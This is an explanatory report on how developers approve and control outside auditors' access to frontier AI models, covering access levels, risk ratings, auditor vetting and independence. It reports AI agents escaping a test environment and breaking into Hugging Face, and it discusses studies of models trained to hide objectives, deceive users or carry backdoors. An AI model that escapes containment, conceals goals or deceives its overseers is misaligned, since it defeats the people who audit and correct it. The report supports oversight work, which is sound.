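# Approval gates and access controls for external audits of frontier AI models

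## What auditors ask to see and who can say yes

In an external audit of an AI model, people not employed by the developer examine the model or the developer's safety practices. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Most of the leading ones are closed, meaning that customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back but never receive the model itself. Anyone who wants to examine more than a customer sees has to ask the developer for access.

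So far auditing has mostly meant testing. Evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for something more demanding, in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against a standard. Both are external audits in the broad sense, and both need permission once they go beyond the public product.

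At the approval gate, a named person or body grants, narrows or refuses that permission. Access controls, such as an expiring account, a monitored laptop or a non-disclosure agreement, then hold the auditor to the decision. Each is of limited use without the other, because approval alone doesn't stop an auditor from copying whatever is on the server, and controls don't help much if the wrong person was approved.

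### The assets and the kinds of access

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. Researchers read them for signs of what the model represents internally, such as whether it treats a statement as false while asserting it. A gradient measures how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the result.

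Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Auditors used to get the last one, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation lab that wants embedded evaluation work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who makes it.

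Training data is the text, code, images and other examples that the model learned from. It can contain personal information, and the way a company selects and filters it is a trade secret that a competitor could copy.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access to all this into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and observe outputs. An evaluator who gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and counts how many it completes needs nothing more.
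- Grey-box access adds some internal signals. The developer might return the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, so that the auditor can see that a dangerous answer was fairly likely even if it never appeared in the sample.
- White-box access opens the whole system: weights, activations, gradients and architecture. An auditor can use the gradients to work out which small change to a prompt pushes the model hardest towards an answer it should refuse, then try that change.
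- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, logs, documents and staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI of November 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it, includes training data and records of flagged behaviour.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model, including those that use gradients, but only through an interface that never releases the weights. They class it as a very light shade of grey-box access. It separates studying the weights from being able to take them away, which "white-box" access otherwise combines, so an approver worried about theft may only need to refuse the latter.

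Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Many reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class seeing these steps as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the auditor's own examples, is white-box for Casper and colleagues. For Charnock and colleagues it is grey-box if the auditor only supplies data and white-box if the auditor also redefines what the training rewards. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside all three categories. Two people could sign an approval for "grey-box access" and honestly disagree about what they had agreed to, so the labels are useful for discussion,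 but an approval has to list the specific kinds of access it covers.

Not every audit needs the deepest access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that internal access was decisive for detecting manipulated audit evidence but less important than data and computing power for measuring fairness.

### Approving, providing and publishing

"The company gave the auditors access" can describe three different powers, and the same party need not hold all of them.

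Legal authority to approve an audit is the power to make the auditor's access lawful. It usually belongs to the developer, which owns the model and grants access by contract, but a statute can give it to an agency or a court instead. In autumn 2026, NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluation of frontier models, and that the European Union's AI Act recommended it but did not require it. Brundage and colleagues likewise write that access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion.

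The developer also controls access in practice, because it holds the servers, issues the accounts and employs the people who know where the records are. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agreed to let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, but it took them much longer to get what they needed. They planned two days on site and spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

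Even when a company acts in good faith, auditors depend on it to know whether they have received everything they asked for. A judge who ordered OpenAI to hand over every transcript would also have needed someone who knows the logging system to say whether the set was complete. Some contracts explicitly give the company control over what assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and selects the staff whom the assessors may interview.

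The remaining power is deciding what the public can read. A contract Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text but redacts confidential material, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by people in the field, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about the access they had.

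An auditor who expects to need the developer's permission again next year has a reason to soften this year's report, whatever the contract says about editorial freedom. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face incident, according to Reuters, and METR and Redwood revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Having an agency or a court approve access instead of the developer would weaken that pressure, but it would not settle who redacts the report or change where the servers are.

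### Three designs and three tests

Under single-authority approval, either the developer or a government agency decides alone. The decision can be quick because no other body has to agree, but this also means no other body can block a bad decision.

In judicial-style approval, an independent person or panel decides whether a reasoned application meets a legal standard. If it does, they issue a limited order that states what the auditor may examine, under what conditions and until when.

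Multi-party approval grants access only when a set number of separate parties agree. A "k-of-n" rule requires k approvals from n approvers. Under a 2-of-3 rule among the developer, an agency and an independent expert body, no party can grant or block access alone.

A developer that loses a 2-of-3 vote is still the one that has to create the account, so any design that lets others overrule the developer also needs a way to make it comply.

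Accountability, speed and misuse are the tests for comparing these designs. Accountability covers who must give reasons, to whom, and what happens after a bad decision. A developer that turns down a request by leaving an email unanswered gives no reasons and usually faces no consequences. Brundage and colleagues propose agreements that spell out rights, permitted uses and penalties, with independent mediation when the parties disagree about scope. They also borrow a penalty from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and count it against the company in the findings. The auditor can impose this penalty without a court, but must be free to publish it.

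Speed is the time from a complete request to usable access. Both ends of that interval need checking, because an approver can look fast by declaring request after request incomplete, and an account may not work until the week after the approval is signed. Speed is separate from how long the access lasts, but slow approval can leave less time for the work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If approval took ten days out of fourteen, four would remain for the audit. Agreed access periods can also be cut short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model and received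 four.

One misuse risk is theft or leaks by the auditors themselves. Charnock and colleagues consider this unlikely but possible, and give the example of a malicious evaluator who prepares a cyberattack using a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse requests. They also describe how an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI worried about this kind of transfer to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work.

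Misuse also includes break-ins by someone who has an honest auditor's password. Each new account gives intruders another way in, so the number of people with access matters even if all of them are trustworthy. Approvers can also misuse the gate for their own ends. A developer can quickly approve auditors it expects to be lenient and delay those likely to cause it trouble. An agency could approve an "audit" to collect material for some other purpose. A test that looked only at the auditors would miss these kinds of misuse.

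### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

A gate can make two errors. A wrongful grant approves access that the approver should have denied, and a wrongful refusal denies access that the approver should have approved. (They are different from the false positives and false negatives of an evaluation, which are mistakes about what the model can do.)

Wrongly granting access is far easier to notice than wrongly refusing it. If an auditor's account leads to a theft of weights, the theft has a date and a victim, and someone signed the approval. If a refusal keeps an auditor from finding a dangerous flaw, quite possibly nobody will ever connect the two, and the flaw will look like an ordinary accident when it turns up after release. An approver judged only on wrongful grants can get a perfect score by refusing every request, while one judged only on wrongful refusals can do so by approving every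 request.

An approver can weigh the two possible errors by comparing their expected losses. Let p be the approver's estimate of the chance that a request should be denied, H the harm from wrongly granting it, and V the value lost by wrongly refusing it. The expected loss is p × H from granting and (1 − p) × V from refusing, so granting is the better choice when p is below V / (V + H).

Suppose a leak would do 99 times as much harm as a missed audit, as might be true when an auditor asks to take away a copy of the weights. The approver should then refuse unless p, the probability that granting access causes a leak, is under 1%. If the two harms are equal, as they might be when an auditor asks to send ordinary queries to an unreleased model, the cut-off is 50%. These numbers are invented and real approvers will dispute them, but the result is still a reason not to apply the same suspicion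 to every kind of access.

Approvers need the power to narrow a request as well as to grant or refuse it, because narrowing a request can make H smaller. For example, a request that would have been refused as a download of the weights may be approved if the auditor instead uses an interface that never releases them.

But narrowing a request can amount to wrongly refusing it. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face investigators worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the break-in. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for that limit, or the limit may have kept the investigators from their best evidence. Outsiders can't tell which unless OpenAI explains the restriction. Delay can have the same effect, since access granted after the release decision is of little use to an auditor whose findings were meant to inform it.

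To catch wrongful refusals, whoever runs an approval gate has to keep a record of the requests the approver refused, narrowed or delayed, with the reasons. When a flaw later comes to light, someone other than the approver has to review that record.

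## What each kind of access finds and what it puts at risk

How strict an approval gate should be depends on what the auditor could learn from an asset and what the developer could lose by sharing it. Researchers have measured what auditors learn in experiments where the right answer is known in advance, often because the researchers planted the flaw themselves. Potential losses are harder to measure, and estimates of them are based mostly on expert opinion and a few public leaks.

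### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's performance depends on access, data and computing power. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the numerical scores behind that output, and higher levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back towards the input. They measured data by the number of queries or replies used to train the probe, and computing power by the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times.

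One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) with gaps of various sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Refusing access to the hidden layers would do this audit little harm, because the gap is calculated from outputs, which the auditor can already see.

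Another task tested whether the probe could detect a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. It used 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries per model. The probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose.

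Those gains only bring the average to about 0.69, although the average includes tiny probes and probes trained on a single query per model. The developer in the experiment was also fairly careless, handing over real activations from the wrong input. A developer that invented activations to fit the query would be harder to catch.

For the last task, lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe had access to the user's question and the model's reply, but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An approver could therefore have granted access to that layer alone with almost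 no loss in the score.

More data made up for part of the missing access. Going from 100 to 3,000 example replies added about 0.17 to the scores of probes that couldn't see any hidden layers, and about 0.06 to those of probes that could. But probes with 3,000 replies and no hidden layer still scored slightly lower (0.90) than probes with 100 replies and a hidden layer (0.92), while probes with 3,000 replies and a hidden layer scored 0.98. On Mistral, however, more data could fully compensate for missing layers. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma, where the text of the reply was already quite revealing. A fixed rule about how much access a lie-detection audit needs could therefore be wrong for the next model.

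These lie-detection scores all come from probes tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on new kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, two of the probes did no better than guessing, and access to the hidden layers gave slightly worse results than access to word probabilities alone. The probes had probably learned the quirks of one type of lie. Anyone who cites a 0.99 detector to justify access to activations should state what the detector was tested on.

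None of these models was at the frontier, and the experiment didn't cover copies of the weights or training data. Unlike a human auditor's questions, the probes couldn't be adapted to previous answers.

Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one kind of access can substitute for another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. An auditor who can only send queries would struggle to find one even with the full training dataset and the developer's specification. Yet they also suggest that word probabilities can partly offset a short evaluation, because an auditor who sees them needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. The disagreement is mostly about which flaw the auditor is looking for. More queries will measure a fairness gap better because it affects the outputs all the time, but a backdoor may affect them only when somebody types the trigger,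 so a thousand more queries could easily miss it.

### Searching for hidden objectives

The 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested the effect of access more realistically. In its auditing game, teams with different levels of access searched a language model for an objective that its trainers had concealed. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not.

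This is good evidence that deep access can matter, but an approver can't tell from it which part of the access to grant, because those who succeeded had both the weights and the training data. If the clues were in the training documents, a supervised search of those documents might have been enough, without sharing the weights. One team's failure is also too little evidence to estimate how often auditors with only query access would fail.

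*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

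The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. That tool had a second AI model write many varied snippets of text, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. None of the tools that read or changed activations did as well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from example conversations. A tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty made things worse, with a success rate of 22.3%.

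It would be easy to read this as saying that auditors don't need internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and the agent would still fail to use it, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same activations. (Several members of the team work at Anthropic, which has an interest in outsiders needing less access, though they released the models and tools so that others can check.)

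The winning tool is called "black-box" because it doesn't look inside the model, but it still needs a way to send text without the chat format, which a developer can leave out of its public product. If an approver heard that black-box tools did best and issued a standard chat account, the auditor would get the version of the tool with the 35.5% result.

Whether queries are enough also seems to depend on how much of its reasoning the model writes down. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for a clinical setting and had an AI agent look for them. It measured how often a model's chain of thought openly used the bias when the model gave the biased answer. That rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of audits that used only queries. If the same holds for frontier models, a developer that shows auditors a tidy summary of the reasoning instead of the original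 could make query access much less useful.

Queries alone can be almost enough when the model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits without seeing any weights, and giving it the weights of two neural networks barely improved its description of them. However, the models take only 25 inputs, so an auditor can change each input in turn and see how the prediction changes. Nobody can test every possible prompt to a frontier model this way. Many of the problems Astra reported were also weakly supported. Of those the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, although most of these were real but small irregularities.

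More internal data can also make an audit look better than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each when white-box material was available and about four when only surface evidence was. But reports still cited almost ten when the researchers shuffled the relevance of the white-box material as a control. The number of activations cited in an auditor's last report is therefore a poor reason to renew its deep access.

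### RUSI's access-risk matrix

The most detailed attempt to rate the risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. Its matrix pairs types of access with possible harms, such as model theft, tampering, bypassed safety measures, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long.

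A "high" rating means that the access is a primary way to cause the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier to cause, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

**Reading internals** rates high for theft, because anyone who can read the weights directly can copy them. It also rates high for accidental exposure, such as someone leaving a weights file in badly configured cloud storage. The row combines weights and activations, so it is less useful to an approver who could grant access to one without the other. De facto white-box access never releases the weights, which removes the easiest route to theft, but Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can still help someone reverse engineer a model and potentially recover some of its parameters.

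**Writing to internals** means changing the model by fine-tuning it, directly editing its weights or activations, or altering its safety controls. It has the worst ratings in the matrix, with high risk for tampering, bypassing safety measures, weaponisation and lingering access. Hurel and colleagues contrast it with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, and its effect ends with the session. Someone with write access could plant a backdoor or train away the model's refusals, and the change would persist for everyone who later used that model.

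This assumes that the altered model reaches other users. An auditor usually fine-tunes a model to find out what it could do without its safety training, and can do this on a separate copy that the developer can delete after the audit. While the copy exists, it may still help someone build malware, but it can't corrupt the product. RUSI's single row covers both fine-tuning a separate copy and directly changing the model that customers will use. I expect almost no audit to need direct changes to the customer model.

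**Training data** rates high for accidental exposure and for what RUSI calls capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about how a company built its model to make a similar one. It rates medium for tampering, since someone who knows how the training pipeline works can target it with poisoned data. But Charnock and colleagues point out that training data helps an auditor infer which dangerous abilities a model may have picked up. The auditor doesn't always need the documents themselves. The developer could disclose what share of the data has both peaceful and harmful uses, and how much of it got past the filters, though the auditor would then have to trust the developer's count.

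**Plain queries** have some of the lowest risk ratings overall, but they rate high for bypassing safety measures because people find jailbreaks by sending prompts. They rate medium for theft because a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. If the auditor also receives word probabilities, these can reveal details such as the model's size and architecture.

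Customers can already query a released model, so giving an auditor the same access adds little risk. The risk is higher when the auditor gets an unreleased model or a "helpful-only" version, but Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access. An approver who grants every black-box request could therefore give an auditor the version of the model that is most useful to a criminal.

The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change. They also say some of the threats are hypothetical. The project was supported by Google, which builds frontier models and has a stake in how much outsiders see, although Hurel and colleagues say the paper's views don't necessarily represent Google's.

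The ratings describe how much each type of access contributes to an attack, so an approver can't use even accurate ratings as estimates of probability or harm. For example, queries rate high for jailbreaks, and reading internals rates high for theft. Theft is harder to undo, because a developer can often patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights.

### Leaks through outsiders

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and the full model, including its weights, later ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Meta had an approval gate, since it chose who received the model, but its access controls were too weak to keep the file with those people. Meta has since deliberately released the weights of newer Llama models, including the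 one used in AuditBench, so the case is better evidence of how weights leak than of how much damage follows.

More recent cases in RUSI's paper involve contractors and software suppliers. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to the public, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the contents. The following month, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen digital keys belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and had used them to take large volumes of data.

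Neither the contractor nor Drift was auditing a model, but evaluators also have shared folders and digital keys that could be exposed. These cases don't show how often evaluators leak information. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models, so the public record may be short partly because incidents go unreported.

A developer faces some risk of theft by its own staff even if it admits no outside auditors. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. The approver's concern is how much an auditor adds to that risk. An auditor who reads activations on a company laptop adds much less than one who takes home a copy of the weights.

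### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) gives black-box access, including the chain of thought, checkpoints from training and versions without safeguards. The auditor also gets the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a broad outline of the training data, details of the safety filters and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
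- Access Level 2 (AL2) adds word probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data and a detailed account of how the developer ran its internal tests. The minimum time stays the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for models with significantly greater capabilities than their predecessors.
- Access Level 3 (AL3) adds full access to activations and gradients, control over what fine-tuning rewards, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them. It might suit a model whose release depends on the audit's results.

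Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though this is their own interpretation. Practice has often fallen short of even AL1. For example, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that November covers training data, so disclosure has begun to change, at least on paper.

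The levels summarize how much an auditor can see, but they aren't ordered by risk. AL2 includes fine-tuning, which RUSI counts as write access, its riskiest category. Full access to the weights starts at AL3, even though RUSI rates reading internals as less risky than writing to them. Charnock and colleagues, however, think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that companies could provide it today.

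Both can be right if they refer to different arrangements. Fine-tuning a separate copy through an interface, on the developer's servers, is very different from editing the weights of a model that is about to go on sale. An approver who grants "AL2" without specifying which copy the auditor may change and where it will run omits the details that matter most for safety.

### Matching the gate to the asset

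For each asset in a request, an approver can first ask whether something less sensitive would produce the same finding. For example, the fairness audit needed more queries, and lie detection needed one hidden layer. If nothing less sensitive would work, the approver should consider the worst possible loss and whether the developer could reverse it. If the developer can undo a mistake by closing an account or deleting a copy, the approver can decide quickly and leave the review for later. The developer can't retrieve leaked weights, so the approver has to ask the hard questions before approving a copy of them.

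The table applies this to the main assets. Its last column is a judgement based on how each loss would happen.

| Asset | What it lets an auditor establish | Worst loss | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | How the model behaves on the prompts the auditor tries, including fairness gaps | A rival trains a model on the answers | No, but customers pose the same risk |
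| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do if its refusals and filters failed | Someone uses it to prepare a cyberattack or other serious crime | Only before the harm occurs, by closing the account |
| Word probabilities | More precise estimates from fewer queries | Clues to the model's size and architecture | No, though the clues lose value as new models replace it |
| Activations and gradients through an interface | Some lies, swapped answers and backdoors that queries may miss | A rival reconstructs parts of the model | No |
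| Fine-tuning of a separate copy | Whether dangerous abilities remain beneath the safety training | Someone misuses the altered copy | Yes, by deleting it, if nobody has misused or copied it |
| Write access to the model customers will use | Little that a separate copy wouldn't reveal | A backdoor reaches every user | Partly, by restoring a clean checkpoint once someone notices |
| A copy of the weights | Anything that requires running or changing the model, without relying on the developer's interface | Anyone can run the model without safeguards | No |
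| Training data | Which dangerous material the model learned from and whether the filters worked | Personal information leaks, or a rival copies the company's methods | No |
| Internal test reports and safety documents | Whether the company's safety claims match its own results | Attackers learn which safeguards are weak | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses |

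## Vetting the auditor and writing the access request

The risk of sharing an asset also depends on who receives it and what they plan to do with it. Before deciding, an approver needs evidence that the auditor is competent, independent and secure, and a written request specific enough to grant, narrow or refuse. An auditor can be vetted once, ahead of many requests, so that vetting doesn't take up the short time auditors get before a release.

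### Competence

Admitting an incompetent auditor puts the assets at risk without any benefit. It can also mislead people, who may conclude from a clean report that a flaw isn't there when the auditor couldn't have found it.

A California law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills collectively, so no one person needs them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough in-house expertise hire subcontractors or form consortia. Each partner adds more people and accounts, so the approver has to vet the partners as well as the lead auditor.

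Credentials are weak evidence of an auditor's skill in such a young field. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A practical test would be more informative. Whoever does the vetting could give applicants one model with a planted flaw and one without, then check whether they find the flaw and whether they wrongly report one in the clean model. The 56 models made for AuditBench show that such a test is possible, but those models are public, so a real test would need new ones.

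Failing that, approvers have to go by track record. For example, the British AI company Faculty had over 400 AI specialists and already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety when the consulting firm Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the company, according to eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). That history is some evidence of Faculty's competence, but approvers checking an auditor's independence also have to look at past work for the same companies.

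### Independence and the Accenture case

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the role includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

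Accenture also does business with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic described a jointly funded centre inside Accenture for designing new AI products for business customers. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic accepted the finding.

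On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter as saying that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. The letter also says those companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators, or make payment depend on what they find. Accenture could meet the conditions on ownership and payment and still fail the one on commercial business. Its joint business group with Anthropic is hard to call insignificant, though Accenture might argue that Anthropic brings in only a small share of its revenue.

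Anthropic has not really answered this objection. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Anthropic did present Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, so it seems to regard some of that commercial experience as a qualification. AFP reports that Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying Accenture directly, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

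Anthropic also plans to bring in other evaluators, which would help if they checked the same claims as Accenture. If each covered a different topic, no other evaluator could notice that Accenture had been too lenient. Accenture could also separate Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude by giving them different managers and bonuses. Separation looks difficult at the top, since Accenture planned to make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its own chief technology officer. Warner told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports.

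Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but it has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence from Anthropic. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though Tom's Guide notes that METR approved the final text.

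An auditor may also hope to be bought by the developer it audits. Goodfire, which analyses the internals of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to study OpenAI's models. The blogger thezvi cites a report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an approver would still want to know whether talks could resume.

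Banning auditors with any tie to the AI companies would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. It makes sense to disqualify auditors with a financial stake in the result, such as shares or a sales partnership. Disclosure may be enough when an auditor has a former colleague at the company or shares a building with it, as long as nobody audits their own past work.

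Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many in the group work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for audits. However, these conditions would also restrict their own employers.

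### Security and exclusivity

An honest and capable auditor can still lose a laptop. Security vetting has to cover the people, their devices and their other clients.

Screening should at least confirm each person's identity and work history and look for undisclosed interests, such as a second job with a rival. It should go deeper for someone who will handle weights than for someone who will send queries. Even thorough screening can't predict what a person will do after a better offer, and it doesn't prevent the use of stolen passwords. A developer could also use screening to keep out a critic, so a rejected auditor should be told the reasons and be able to have someone else review them.

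Device rules have to protect both sides. The developer can't stop auditors from copying files if they work entirely on their own laptops, but its staff may be able to read the draft findings if the auditors work entirely on company laptops. One solution is to keep sensitive material on a locked-down company machine and notes and drafts on the auditor's own, with a security check on any file that moves between them. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see it, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to rely on what those members are allowed to tell them.

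According to a person who spoke to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to keep trade secrets from rivals.

The ban could be a serious drawback because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate NPR attributes to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic in October 2026 and agreed to assess OpenAI's models in November. If the ban applied to whole organisations and covered both kinds of work, METR would have had to choose between the two jobs.

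An exclusivity rule for individuals would limit audit capacity less than one for whole organisations. Suppose an organisation has 12 qualified people and each audit needs six, the size of the Apollo team due to spend four months at OpenAI. The organisation could serve two labs at once if the rule applied to individuals, but only one if it applied to organisations. A large firm could form separate teams even more easily. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Exclusivity rules could therefore favour big consultancies, which are also more likely to have other business with the labs.

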